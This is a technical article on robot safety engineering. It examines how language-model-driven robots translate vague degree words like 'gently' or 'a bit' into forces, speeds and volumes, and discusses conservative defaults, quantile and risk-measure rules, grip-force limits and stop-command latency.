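# Conservative defaults and hard limits for robots that misread words of degree

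## How a word like "gently" becomes a force, a speed or a volume

Spoken instructions to robots can include degree terms, words that indicate how much, how hard or how fast without giving a number. A person might ask for "a bit" of tea, or tell the robot to hold a cup "gently" or move its arm "quickly". Motors need a number, so software supplies one. This number, called the magnitude, may be a volume, a force, a speed or a temperature. A poor choice may only waste time or break a box, but near people it can scald, crush or strike someone. Engineers can limit the error in several ways, and how well each works depends on where the number comes from.

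Suppose someone says "pour me a bit of tea and pass it gently" to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a model turns the text into magnitudes. It might choose 100 grams for "a bit", and for "gently" a grip of 5 newtons (roughly the weight of a half-liter bottle of water) and a hand speed of 0.1 meters per second. These figures are invented, and nothing in the request fixes them. Another model could just as easily choose 200 grams and 15 newtons, or apply "gently" only to the speed. The controller, a fast program that compares measurements with the target many times a second and corrects the motors, receives the numbers but not the word "gently". If the target is 15 newtons, it tries to hold 15 newtons. Finally, the robot pours the tea, grips the china cup and passes it to the person.

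The last stage adds its own errors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVLA*, had a robot pour exactly 100, 200 or 300 grams of water from a coffee pot, with no scale to read during the pour. π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, missed by 66.6 grams on average in the 15 trials it completed. The researchers' own method, which estimates the mass already poured and predicts how much more will run out while the pot tilts back, missed by 13.1 grams. At the 100-gram target, π0.5 was off by 69 grams on average. A robot could therefore turn "a bit" into a sensible 100 grams and still leave about 30 grams in the cup, or about 170.

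### Three places to choose the number

In some systems a language model sets a parameter and ordinary control software uses it to control the robot. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BRIDGE, which lets a person adjust a robot by voice while it scratches their arm, feeds them or wipes them with a cloth. The robot starts with a planned path on which every point has a speed and a force. GPT-4.1 receives the person's words and a compact description of the path, and returns a multiplier. By default, "go slower" gives 0.5 and a plain request for more gives 2. Examples in the prompt steer "slightly" and "much" toward smaller and larger changes, up to a factor of 3. *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs* (2021) had already treated "a little" and "much" as multipliers on the adverbs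 they modify.

When a word is turned into a multiplier, the result depends on the value already in the plan. Halving a 20-newton press leaves 10 newtons, which may still be too much, while halving a 4-newton press leaves 2. Changes also compound in BRIDGE, so someone who says "much harder" twice, and gets the full factor of 3 each time, ends up with nine times the original force. Speed has a separate cap of 0.1 meters per second.

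A designer can instead give the model a permitted range and let it pick a value within it. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that did this for a gripper's opening width and force. "Hold it lightly" lowered the force, "hold it firmly" raised it, and "tighten it a little" produced a smaller change. The changes went in the right direction, but that is easier to get right than their size.

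Other systems have the language model write code. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, Parikka and Pieters (2025) used a code-writing model to control an industrial arm by voice. "Move a little down" produced a few lines of Python that subtract 0.05 from the hand's height in meters, so "a little" became 5 centimeters. "Draw a small circle" also produced a radius of 5 centimeters. Parikka and Pieters regard the 5 centimeters as a reasonable assumption, and it probably is over an empty workbench, but it may not be over somebody's fingers. Because the number appears in a readable line of code, a person or a checking program could catch it before the arm moves.

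Current models write far more than one line of code. In Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *FORCA*, Claude Fable 5 writes whole programs, including a loop that reads a force sensor in the robot's wrist 100 times a second and adjusts the motion. The program then runs without the model, so a force the model chose while writing it applies to every contact in that run, even if the situation changes. A fixed limit of 30 newtons stops the robot whatever the program contains.

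A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands, has no such line to read. It learns what "fast" or "gentle" means from the human demonstrations in its training data, and *TempoVLA* (2026) describes its speed as "silently inherited" from them. In *TempoBridge*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such words affect speed. They ran π0.5 on 40 simulated tasks with "quickly" and "slowly" in the instructions and compared the speed of the robot's hand. Among the successful runs that allowed a comparison, "quickly" was faster than "slowly" 52.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

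One remedy detects the tempo word in the network's internal activity and multiplies the commanded movements by a fixed 1.3 or 0.7. This put the speeds in the right order 89.7% of the time, but the median ratio of measured speeds was 1.58, below the commanded ratio of 1.86 (1.3 divided by 0.7). The detector was also uneven on words not used to build it, classing "rapidly" as fast in 98.3% of cases but "carefully" as slow in only 57.9%. Missing "carefully" is a problem because people are likely to use it when, for example, a cup is full.

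### The Tabero experiment

Speed tests of this kind show whether a word has any effect. The most useful evidence on the size of the error is a grip-force experiment in *Tabero* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). In simulation, a robot arm with touch-sensing fingertips picked up nine grocery items, including butter, milk and alphabet soup, and put them in a basket. A vision-language-action model with touch added predicts both the arm's motion and the force the fingertips should exert, and a controller adjusts the gripper to match that force.

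To teach the model what the words mean, the researchers replayed the same recorded motions with the gripper set to different stiffnesses. The simulated gripper behaves much like a spring once it has closed on something, so the steady squeeze is approximately

$$F_{\text{static}} \approx K_p \cdot \delta$$

where $K_p$ is the stiffness and $\delta$ is the distance by which the commanded finger position lies inside the object. Replays with $K_p$ = 2000 newtons per meter got the words "firmly" or "tightly" in their instructions, and replays with 200 got "gently" or "softly". If the command lies 10 millimeters inside the object, those settings give 20 newtons and 2 newtons. "Gently" meant a tenth of "firmly" because the researchers had set it so.

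They then tested the model on the four training words and two new ones, "lightly" and "forcefully", and recorded how often the task succeeded and how hard the gripper squeezed for each word. They defined grip force as twice the smaller of the two fingertip forces. The average is over the time in contact, and the peak is the mean of the highest 5% of values in a run.

| Word in the instruction | In the training data | Average grip force (N) | Peak grip force (N) | Success rate |
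|---|---|---|---|---|
| firmly, tightly | yes | 32.4 | 62.7 | 86% |
| gently, softly | yes | 3.7 | 11.4 | 52% |
| lightly | no | 14.5 | 40.8 | 61% |
| forcefully | no | 18.1 | 49.7 | 64% |

"Lightly" produced 3.9 times the average force of "gently", though most English speakers would consider the two words close in meaning. Wu and colleagues interpret the result fairly generously, noting correctly that the untrained words, "lightly" and "forcefully", produced intermediate forces in the right order. But little more than the order was preserved. The trained words, "gently" and "firmly", differ by a factor of nearly nine, while "forcefully" exceeds "lightly" by only a quarter. Both untrained words fell toward the middle of the trained range, with "forcefully" almost exactly at the midpoint.

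The average also doesn't show how the force varies between runs, which would matter to a person in the gripper's way. A mean of 14.5 newtons could come from a moderate squeeze every time, or from a firm grip in about 38% of runs and a gentle one in the rest. That mixture would peak near 31 newtons, well below the 40.8 in the table, so the real pattern is probably more complicated than either.

The factor of four applies to one version of the model. Two other versions, which received touch as fingertip forces or as images of the sensor surface, squeezed about 2.9 times as hard for "lightly" as for "gently". The force for a trained word also depends on the training data. When the researchers built a training set with "gently" at 25% of full stiffness instead of 10%, the resulting model gripped with 8.5 newtons for "gently" instead of 3.7. A third training set recorded only "open" and "close"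 commands for the gripper, so the robot had no way to grip more lightly, and it used 34.6 newtons for "gently" and 35.8 for "firmly".

Simulated forces are also not a reliable guide to real ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reprint the table in a follow-up, *Tacinf*, with the caution that it relates words to forces and does not calibrate absolute magnitudes. They also tested four models, trained on simulated data for a new set of tasks, on a physical arm handling three grocery items. In simulation, "firmly" produced 2.5 to 2.7 times the force of "gently". On the real arm, the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.7, and for three of the four models "gently" produced more force than it had in simulation. The fingertip sensors only estimate force, so the trend is more reliable than the exact ratios.

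### Harm over seconds and harm in an instant

The Tabero gripper squeezed groceries, and no person took part. The harm a wrong number can do to a person depends on whether it sets a volume, a force or a speed. A scald depends on the volume and temperature of the hot liquid that reaches the skin, so misreading "a bit" can make it worse. A crush injury depends on the force, which "gently" limits, and on the area over which it presses. A collision injury depends mainly on speed, which "quickly" changes, and on the mass that the moving arm brings to the point of contact.

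These harms also take different amounts of time to develop. Excess volume builds up gradually. If tea flows at 10 grams a second and the robot has taken "a bit" to mean 200 grams when the person wanted 100, the person has ten seconds to see the cup filling too far and object. The robot then needs time to respond. In BRIDGE, the motion changed an average of 1.7 seconds after the end of an utterance. BRIDGE pauses the robot while it works out the change, but a robot that kept pouring would add another 17 grams in that time, which is a nuisance if the cup has some room left.

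An arm that moves at 0.5 meters per second because someone said "quickly" travels 85 centimeters in 1.7 seconds. It would reach a hand 20 centimeters away in 0.4 seconds, before most people could finish saying "stop".

A gripper can crush something with its steady squeeze or with the impact when its fingers first touch the object. Wu and colleagues describe the impact force as proportional to the gripper's damping (its resistance to motion) multiplied by its closing speed. With fingers closing at 5 centimeters per second, that product is 5 newtons at the "firmly" damping setting of 100 newton-seconds per meter and half a newton at the "gently" setting of 10. A person may be able to pull free or call out while a squeeze tightens, but not during the impact. The averages understate such spikes. Even for "gently", the peak in the table is three times the mean.

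A smaller force, speed or volume is usually safer, but not always. A grip that is too light makes a cup more likely to slip. Filling a cup is slow, but a dropped cup empties at once and can scald someone if the liquid is hot. With "gently" in the instruction, the Tabero model completed only 52% of its tasks.

Four protections can keep a badly chosen magnitude from causing an injury. A conservative default is the value the software uses when the meaning is uncertain, chosen to err on the less harmful side. Incremental execution means doing part of the action, then checking the result or waiting for the person before continuing. For example, a robot might pour 30 grams of tea and pause instead of pouring 100 grams at once. Asking first means the robot asks a question such as "half a cup?" before it acts. A hard limit is a bound, such as a ceiling on the speed commands that reach the motors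 or on the force at the point of contact, that a separate component enforces and that neither the instruction nor the language model can change.

Small steps work well against harms that develop slowly. A robot pouring a drink can detect that the cup is getting too full and stop before the next step. Small steps help much less with a fast arm, which can hit someone within a single step. Safety then depends almost entirely on what was set before the arm moved: the default speed, the user's answer to any question the robot asked, and the hard limit.

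## Why too little is usually the safer error, and when it is not

A robot faces the same kind of choice with every degree term as it does with its default speed. If "a bit" of tea could mean 60 milliliters or 150, the robot still has to pour some amount, and that amount will probably be wrong for this speaker. A conservative default often makes the error larger, but in the direction that does less harm.

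The speaker has a magnitude $x$ in mind, and the robot acts on a magnitude $a$. The robot cannot observe $x$. At best it has a range of plausible values and a probability for each. A default is conservative if it shifts $a$ away from the middle of that range, toward the side where an error of a given size does less harm. A conservative $a$ need not be small, though "conservative" and "low" are easy to confuse because with hot tea the less harmful side is almost always the low one.

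The argument for going low has four premises:

1. Harm grows with the magnitude: more liquid, force or speed hurts more.
2. The robot can make up a shortfall afterwards.
3. A shortfall costs little in the meantime.
4. The robot has a usable estimate of what the speaker may have meant.

Tea fits the premises about harm, repair and what the person misses about as well as any example does. A fuller cup spills more on a lap, the robot can add tea in seconds, and an underfilled cup leaves the person a sip or two short. The premise about the estimate is less certain, for tea and for every other degree term.

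### How far below the middle

Suppose every milliliter too much costs $c_o$ and every milliliter too little costs $c_u$, and let $F(a)$ be the probability that the speaker wanted less than $a$. Now add one more milliliter to $a$. If the speaker wanted less than $a$, the addition costs $c_o$. If the speaker wanted more, it saves $c_u$. On average the extra milliliter pays as long as $c_u(1 - F(a))$ exceeds $c_o F(a)$, so the best amount $a^*$ lies where the two are equal:

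$$F(a^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

The robot should choose the amount that has probability $c_u/(c_u + c_o)$ of exceeding the intended amount. The rule comes from inventory theory, where it gives the number of copies a newspaper seller should order before knowing the day's demand. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) calls the fraction $c_u/(c_u + c_o)$ the "critical quantile".

Suppose the intended volume of "a bit" has a median of 100 ml and follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, about two thirds of speakers want between 61 and 165 ml. If overpouring is nine times as bad as underpouring, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the 10% point of this distribution is $100 \cdot e^{-1.28 \times 0.5}$, about 53 ml.

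| Cost of 1 ml too much, relative to 1 ml too little | Chance that the speaker wanted less | Amount poured | Average excess | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 ml | 15 ml | 28 ml |
| 3 | 25% | 71 ml | 4 ml | 46 ml |
| 9 | 10% | 53 ml | 1 ml | 62 ml |
| 99 | 1% | 31 ml | under 0.1 ml | 82 ml |

The averages cover all speakers, including those for whom the robot made the opposite error. At 53 ml the robot almost never pours too much, but it leaves the average speaker 62 ml short. If a missing milliliter counts as one unit and an extra milliliter as nine, the average penalty is about 71 units, compared with 164 for pouring the median. Pouring nothing would give a penalty of 113, so at this ratio it is still better than pouring the median.

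The cost ratio of 9 is invented, and a designer would struggle to measure the real one, but the answer is not very sensitive to it. Raising the ratio elevenfold, from 9 to 99, cuts the pour by less than half.

A bigger worry is the assumption that each extra milliliter does the same harm. A large splash on the skin is probably worse than ten small ones. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) extends the rule to losses that grow faster than the size of the error. If the cost of overpouring is $k$ times the square of the excess, the same step of adding one milliliter gives

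$$2k \cdot E[\text{excess at } a^*] = c_u\,(1 - F(a^*))$$

The left side now contains the average excess instead of the chance of any excess. Two words with the same 10% point can therefore need different defaults, because the rare speakers who wanted only a sip raise the average excess more the further their amounts fall below everyone else's.

### When the estimate is wrong

All of this assumes the distribution is known, but a language model has to supply it, and the evidence on how well models do this is discouraging. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to act on requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" by setting a share of working time. Ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced only five different median values. With the model's randomness switched off, "slightly", "marginally",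 "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced 50% in all 30 runs. "Moderately" produced 45%, less than "slightly".

The middle of a scale is a conservative choice only if too much and too little are equally bad. Tabach tentatively reads 50% as a hedge, the value that commits the model to least, but a robot that filled a cup halfway whenever someone said "slightly" would not be especially safe with hot tea.

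When the request also stated the current share, the words kept their order at low starting values, but at a starting value of 75%, all ten words produced 80%. So the number depended on the word when there was plenty of room to move, and otherwise on the starting point. This test used time budgets and one small model, so the results may not apply to a robot pouring tea. Still, they give designers no support for expecting the model itself to err toward a small change when it reads "slightly".

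But the quantile rule needs the spread as well as a best guess, and language models' errors in estimating the spread are large. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 9.5% for Haiku 4.5), and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Newer models have since replaced these and may have improved.

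In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), the models' 99% intervals on rough-estimation questions contained the answer 65% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the models behave as if they sampled from a truncated version of their own distribution, neglecting the tails. This is a problem for the quantile rule, which takes its answer from a tail.

A 95% interval that covers the true value only 44% of the time is too narrow by a factor of about 3.4, if the errors follow a bell curve and the center is right. In the tea example, a model with that fault would report a log standard deviation of 0.15 when the true value is 0.5. The 10% point would move up from 53 ml to 83 ml, and 35% of speakers, instead of 10%, would get more than they wanted. A misplaced center causes a larger error. If the model puts the median at 200 ml when it is really 100 ml, the rule pours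 105 ml, which is too much for 54% of speakers. Neither fault can be detected from the pour size alone.

Hobor and colleagues also tested a correction called conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions, measured how far the true answers lay from the guesses relative to the stated interval width, and stretched the remaining intervals by the factor needed for those questions. Coverage then came close to 95% for most combinations of model, setting and dataset. The method needs cases with known answers. A survey provides them for population statistics, but for "a bit" someone has to record what people wanted, for instance the level at which they said "stop". A robot with 20 such records for its household could do without the language model and pour the second-smallest amount, which is the 10% point of the sample. With only 20 records that estimate is rough, and guests may want different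 amounts.

Designers apparently can't count on a model's errors to fall on the harmless side, because their direction changes with the subject. The models in the Hobor study guessed low on health statistics, with a median of 18.0% where the true median was 40.3%. On grip force, models guess high. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, a model that reads images, choose a gripper's force from one photograph of each object. Over 150 grasps of 30 objects, 34% of the forces were too high (more than three times the minimum needed, or 4 newtons above it) and 3% were too low.

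The researchers concluded that the models chose too much force because they tended to guess a friction coefficient and apply a textbook formula for rigid fingers. The real fingers were soft and wrapped around the object, so they held better than the formula predicted. For a 236-gram box of crackers, a model chose 5.5 newtons, 2.75 times the force needed, and the grip crushed the box.

### Harm that starts at a threshold

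Crushing a box also differs from pouring slightly more tea than someone wanted, because the box is unharmed until the force passes some value, and then it collapses. Overflow works the same way, since the tea does no harm until it passes the brim and runs over somebody's fingers. In both cases, the robot is uncertain about what the speaker wants and where the threshold lies.

The usual tool is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of crossing the limit. The robot takes the largest amount whose chance of crossing is at most some small value, say 1%. Suppose a camera estimates the free space in a mug at 150 ml, with a bell-curve error whose standard deviation is 20 ml. There is then a 1% chance that the free space is less than 150 − 2.33 × 20, or about 103 ml, so the robot should pour no more than that. If the quantile rule gives 130 ml for "plenty", the cap reduces it to 103 ml,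 but it doesn't change the 53 ml the rule gives for "a bit".

A probability cap has a blind spot, which Majumdar and Pavone describe in a paper on risk measures for robots. A cap limits how often costs exceed a value and ignores by how much they do. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, illustrate it with two options and three outcomes:

| Probability of the outcome | 40% | 40% | 20% |
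|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of the second option | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

If a robot compares the two options by the lowest cost that each has at most a 30% chance of exceeding, it gets 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second. It therefore prefers the second, which has a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

The alternative is the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst cases, here the worst 30%. For the first option, that average includes all of the 20% outcome and 10 percentage points of the 40% outcome next to it, so it is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2)/0.3, or about 2.7. For the second it is nearly 7 billion. The designer chooses the share of cases to average. At 100% the measure is the ordinary mean, and near zero it approaches the single worst case. Neither end suits a robot near people, because few passengers would accept a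 car that is safe only on average, and a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage", as Majumdar and Pavone put it.

The navigation planner in *RCSP* (2026) applies the measure to velocity commands. It simulates each candidate command against many sampled futures and scores it by its average progress toward the goal, minus a multiple of the average risk in the worst share of those futures. A command that looks fine on average ranks lower if a few of its futures end in a near miss. This suits a word like "quickly", because most fast motions end well and the harm comes from the few that don't.

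Probability caps and worst-case averages can also work together, and a simulated household robot from 2026 shows how. In Mabrok (2026), *Open-World Law-to-Action*, a robot opens doors, drawers and taps in response to requests such as "open the cupboard halfway, gently". "Gently" limits both the speed of the door and the speed at which it meets its end stop, and the stop may be hidden inside the cupboard. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5.5, guesses from a picture how far the door opens. The robot turns the guess into a probability distribution for the stop and finds its 1% quantile, the angle $q_{1\%}$ that the stop lies beyond with 99% probability. At door angle $q$ the speed may not exceed

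$$v_{\max}(q) = \max\left(v_{\text{creep}},\ \sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,(q_{1\%} - q)}\right)$$

where $a_{\text{brake}}$ is the deceleration the robot can achieve. Once the door has passed $q_{1\%}$, the second term is zero. The square root is the ordinary braking-distance formula, so the robot can always slow to a creep before it reaches the earliest plausible stop.

The robot's speed depends on the spread of the distribution. Suppose the model's estimate is 1.5 radians (86 degrees) with a stated spread of 0.3. The 1% quantile is then 0.8 radians, and the door may swing quickly through much of its first 46 degrees. Mabrok does not trust the stated spread and widens it to at least half the estimate, here 0.75. That puts the 1% quantile at or behind the closed position, so the robot starts very slowly. Once the door has reached 1 radian without meeting the stop, the robot can rule out all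 the nearer positions, but the 1% quantile is still only about one degree ahead.

This is slow, but it completed more tasks than the alternatives. On 114 development tasks in simulated kitchens, the robot completed 57 with the model's own ranges, 80 when it ignored the model's numbers, and 91 with the widened ranges. The overconfident estimate was worse than no estimate because the robot expected the stop to be farther away than it was and hit it. As Mabrok notes, the 1% holds under the robot's own beliefs, and it does not cover every way those beliefs could be wrong.

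A planner that must be safe for every plausible position of the stop never moves, since the stop could always be just ahead. Mabrok's planner instead limits the average penalty for speed and impact over the worst 25% of sampled cases. To keep the robot from getting stuck, it never sets the speed limit below a creep speed at which contact does no harm.

### Holding a mug "gently"

So far the dangerous direction has been up. Now take a mug of tea that weighs 0.35 kilograms, and a robot that holds it with two fingers pressing on its sides. Nothing supports the mug from below, so friction carries its whole weight. Each finger can carry at most the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the force with which it presses. The sum $F$ of the two finger forces must therefore satisfy

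$$F \ge \frac{m g}{\mu} = \frac{0.35 \times 9.81}{0.4} \approx 8.6 \text{ newtons}$$

for a friction coefficient of 0.4, which comes to 4.3 newtons per finger. Below that the mug slips. The Tabero model's average for "gently", 3.7 newtons by the same two-finger sum, could hold about 150 grams and would drop this mug. Its 14.5 newtons for "lightly", which looked like the mistake in that experiment, would hold it.

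The minimum grip force also changes. Adding 100 grams of tea raises it from 8.6 to 11 newtons, so misreading "a bit" can make a previously adequate grip too weak. Without the extra tea, lifting the mug with an upward acceleration of 2 meters per second squared raises the minimum from 8.6 to 10.3 newtons. If spilled tea halves the friction instead, the minimum doubles from 8.6 to 17.2 newtons.

A robot can sometimes make up a shortfall in grip force, as it can with tea. When Shang and colleagues put seven similar past grasps into their model's prompt, forces that were too high fell from 34% to 1.3%, while forces that were too low rose from 3% to 11.3%. They then switched on a routine that detects slipping and tightens the grip, and all the too-weak grasps succeeded. Starting low is a reasonable default for a gripper with that routine.

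The routine takes time, however. At 3.7 newtons, friction carries only 1.5 newtons of the mug's 3.4-newton weight, so the mug accelerates downward at 5.6 meters per second squared. Shang and colleagues give a tenth of a second as the upper bound on their slip detector's delay. In that time the mug slides nearly 3 centimeters, which may be the whole height of the fingertip. It is safest to find the right grip while the mug still stands on the table. To measure the minimum force for each object, the researchers started at 0.25 newtons and lifted at half a centimeter per second, tightening at each slip. Even this slow procedure failed for ten of their 129 objects, including a drill, a bottle of bleach and a bag of sugar.

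Without reliable slip detection, the conservative default for grip force is high, because the robot does not know the friction coefficient exactly. If its estimate has a median of 0.4 and a log standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 1% chance that the true value is below 0.2. A robot that accepts a 1% chance of dropping the mug must therefore squeeze with about 17 newtons. Here the probability cap from the overflowing cup sets a minimum force instead of a maximum amount.

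People also inevitably press somewhat harder than the minimum when they grip, according to *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces*. In the experiment in *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, all participants but one gripped well above the force at which the object would have slipped, by 4.6 newtons on average. They often began a trial at 10 to 12 newtons and eased to about 8 as it went on, either because they had learned the load or because they were tired. Starting high and then easing off is the reverse of the order for pouring.

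Safe grip force can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A surgical grasper that squeezes too hard injures tissue, and one that squeezes too lightly lets it slip, as *Encouraging and Detecting Preferential Incipient Slip for Use in Slip Prevention* describes. The safe range between the two can be narrow or even empty. In the trials by Shang and colleagues, a paper cup crumpled slightly at 0.5 newtons. Two fingers with a friction coefficient of 1.2 would have to squeeze with 1.6 newtons to hold a cup like that with 200 grams of tea in it. A full cup may be stiffer than an empty one, but if no force can hold the cup without crushing it, a better guess at "gently" will not help. The robot has to support the cup from below or leave it on the table.

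Some shortfalls harm a person directly. Suppose a robot helps someone weighing 70 kilograms out of a chair and carries 30% of their weight, about 206 newtons. Halfway up, the person says "gentler", perhaps because the robot's hand is pressing on a rib. Wang and colleagues' prompt for BRIDGE maps "gentler" to a multiplier below one, which is sensible for the scratching and wiping that BRIDGE does. Here, a multiplier of one half would remove 103 newtons of support while the person depends on it, and adding force later cannot undo a fall. The robot should probably spread the same force over a larger area or lower the person back into the chair.

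Moving too slowly can also be the more harmful error. If a robot's hand has pinned someone's forearm against a table and the person gasps "slowly!", a slow withdrawal prolongs the squeeze. Backing off 1 centimeter takes 2 seconds at 5 millimeters per second but only 0.1 seconds at 100 millimeters per second.

Whether too little or too much force is safer therefore depends on the task, not on the word. "Gently" should mean less force when the robot wipes an arm, a force within a window when it holds a mug, and hardly any reduction when it holds up a person. One design computes the window first and then uses the degree term to set a position within it. If the mug slips below 8.6 newtons and the designer allows at most 40, "gently" could mean 10% of the way up, or 11.7 newtons, and "firmly" 90%. When friction is uncertain, the lower edge should be the 17 newtons from the probability cap, which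 raises "gently" to about 19. That may seem a poor translation of the word, but it makes the robot less likely to drop the mug.

### The case against a timid robot

Even where low is the safe side, one objection is that a robot that always errs low is useless and provokes people into overriding it. In the tea example, the robot pours 53 ml and the person, who wanted 100 ml, says "more". The robot now knows that the intended amount is above 53 ml. If it applies the same 10% rule to the part of the distribution above that, it fills the cup to 64 ml. The next "more" brings it to 74 ml. The person has to ask six times before the cup holds 100 ml, and almost anyone would give up or change their wording well before then.

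The change of wording is the more worrying outcome. A person who learns that "a bit" produces a mouthful will start to say "a lot". At nine to one, someone who wants 100 ml has to use a word with a median of about 190 ml. If they then use that word with a visitor's robot, or with the same robot after an update, they get about twice the tea they want. In a system like BRIDGE, where each request multiplies the current value, impatient requests escalate even faster.

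Correcting the inputs to the rule, without changing the rule itself, partly answers the objection. A shortfall that takes six requests to correct is not minor, so $c_u$ was too low. At a cost ratio of three instead of nine, the robot starts at 71 ml, goes to 92 ml after the first "more" and to 110 ml after the second. For lukewarm tea on a table, even three may be too high.

A better estimate also lets the robot act more boldly at no extra risk. If the robot learns this person's habits and the log standard deviation really falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the same 10% rule gives 77 ml instead of 53. Mabrok's simulated robot got a similar benefit from exploring. Before it turned a valve "halfway", it could sweep slowly to the end stop to find out where halfway was. On 40 simulated valves, with six instructions for each, it succeeded 98% of the time and broke no limits. The same cautious planner without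 the exploratory sweeps succeeded 61% of the time, and a version that simply acted on its best guess broke a limit in 20% of episodes. Much of what looks like timidity is a lack of information that the robot can get from a few seconds of careful movement. No user was waiting in these simulations, though, and slow sweeps may try a person's patience.

A robot also should not simply obey a person who insists. Someone who says "more" tells the robot something about what they want, but usually nothing new about how much room is left in the mug or how hard the gripper can squeeze before something breaks. A robot that estimates the person's wishes and the physical limit separately can raise the first estimate with each request and leave the second unchanged. With the mug from the overflow example, it would readily go past 53 ml, stop at 103 ml, and stay there however often the person repeats the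 request, until it has checked the mug again.

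## Acting in small steps and stopping in time

A robot that stops at 103 ml and checks the mug before it pours any more is already working in steps. For tea, the loop of incremental execution looks like this:

1. Act: pour a portion, say 25 ml, and tilt the jug back.
2. Measure: read the level in the mug, or the weight that has left the jug.
3. Compare: work out how much is still missing and how much room is left.
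4. Pause: give the person time to say "more" or "stop".
5. Continue with another portion, or put the jug down.

Measuring lets the robot correct errors in pouring but not a misread word, because no sensor shows how much tea the person had in mind. The robot pauses so that the person can correct any misreading.

Suppose each pour can be up to 20% above or below the robot's target. A single pour aimed at 100 ml delivers between 80 and 120 ml. If the robot instead aims for 80% of the missing amount, measures, and repeats, the first pour delivers between 64 and 96 ml, leaving at most 36 ml missing. At most 13 ml is missing after the second pour and 5 ml after the third, and the mug never holds more than 100 ml. Measuring after each pour lets the robot correct for earlier errors, so only the error of the last, small pour remains.

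Faroni, Odesco and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling*, tested a version of this on a robot arm that poured water from a wine bottle and could see the level only between pours. The robot had to finish within 2.5 percentage points of a target level, using a model built from 5 to 40 example pours. A planner that did not allow for errors in the model's predictions succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs and usually failed by overshooting the target. The paper's planner, which avoided pours whose outcome the model could not predict well, succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs and needed about one extra pour on average. A cruder planner, which assumed that an uncertain pour would deliver more than predicted, did almost as well. The water was dyed and the container was transparent, so the level was easier to read than it would be with tea in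 a china mug.

### What still flows after "stop"

Nobody called out while that robot was pouring. When someone does, the result depends on overshoot, the amount by which the physical result exceeds the value at the moment of the stop command. The jug keeps pouring while the microphone picks up the word, the recognizer turns the sound into text, a model works out what the text means, and the motors start to move. Then a little more runs out while the jug tilts back. At a steady flow rate $q$, the overshoot is

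$$O = q\,(t_{\text{hear}} + t_{\text{recognize}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{motor}}) + V_{\text{tail}}$$

where $V_{\text{tail}}$ is the volume that runs out during the tilt back. With a flow of 15 ml per second, a total delay of 2 seconds and a tail of 10 ml, the overshoot is 15 × 2 + 10 = 40 ml.

An overshoot of that size can make a spoken stop useless. Suppose the robot takes "a bit" to mean 100 ml, but the person wants 60 ml. The mug reaches 60 ml after four seconds, and the person immediately says "stop". The robot begins to tilt the jug back at six seconds, when the mug holds 90 ml. Another 10 ml pours out as the jug tilts, so the mug ends up with 100 ml, the same amount as if the person had said nothing.

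Two seconds is a realistic delay. In *OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten people controlled a moving robot through a ring with a microphone and a motion sensor. The median time from the cue to the robot standing still was 2.18 seconds with a spoken "stop" and 1.24 seconds with a hand gesture. In the pouring example, the gesture would cut the overshoot from about 43 ml to 29 ml.

Much of the delay comes from software. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), the language model alone took 1.2 to 1.3 seconds on average to respond, though the models used are now old. Another robot arm, in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), sends its audio to the recognizer in one-second chunks. A word that ends at a random point in a chunk waits half a second on average before recognition starts, and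 in that time 7 or 8 ml pours out at our flow rate. *Casting Everything to Online API Services* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, suggests processing the audio as it comes in. That matters most for "stop", because a system that waits for the speaker to fall silent delays every command by the length of that wait.

### The largest safe step

Let $R$ be the room left in the mug and $s$ the amount poured in this step when the stop command comes. The mug does not overflow as long as $s + O$ is at most $R$, so the largest safe step is

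$$s_{\max} = R - O$$

With a cautious estimate of 103 ml of room in the mug and an overshoot of 40 ml, the largest step allowed is 63 ml. Using the camera's best guess of 150 ml instead would allow a step of 110 ml, and the mug would overflow half the time even if the robot were told to stop at that point.

The formula should use the delay of the slowest stop the robot relies on. If the robot ends the step itself with a sensor and takes 0.2 seconds to react, the overshoot falls to 13 ml and the step can grow to 90 ml. If the mug has only 35 ml of room, no step is safe at 15 ml per second with a spoken stop. Slowing the pour to 5 ml per second reduces the overshoot to 20 ml, or less if the slower stream also has a shorter tail, and allows a step of 15 ml.

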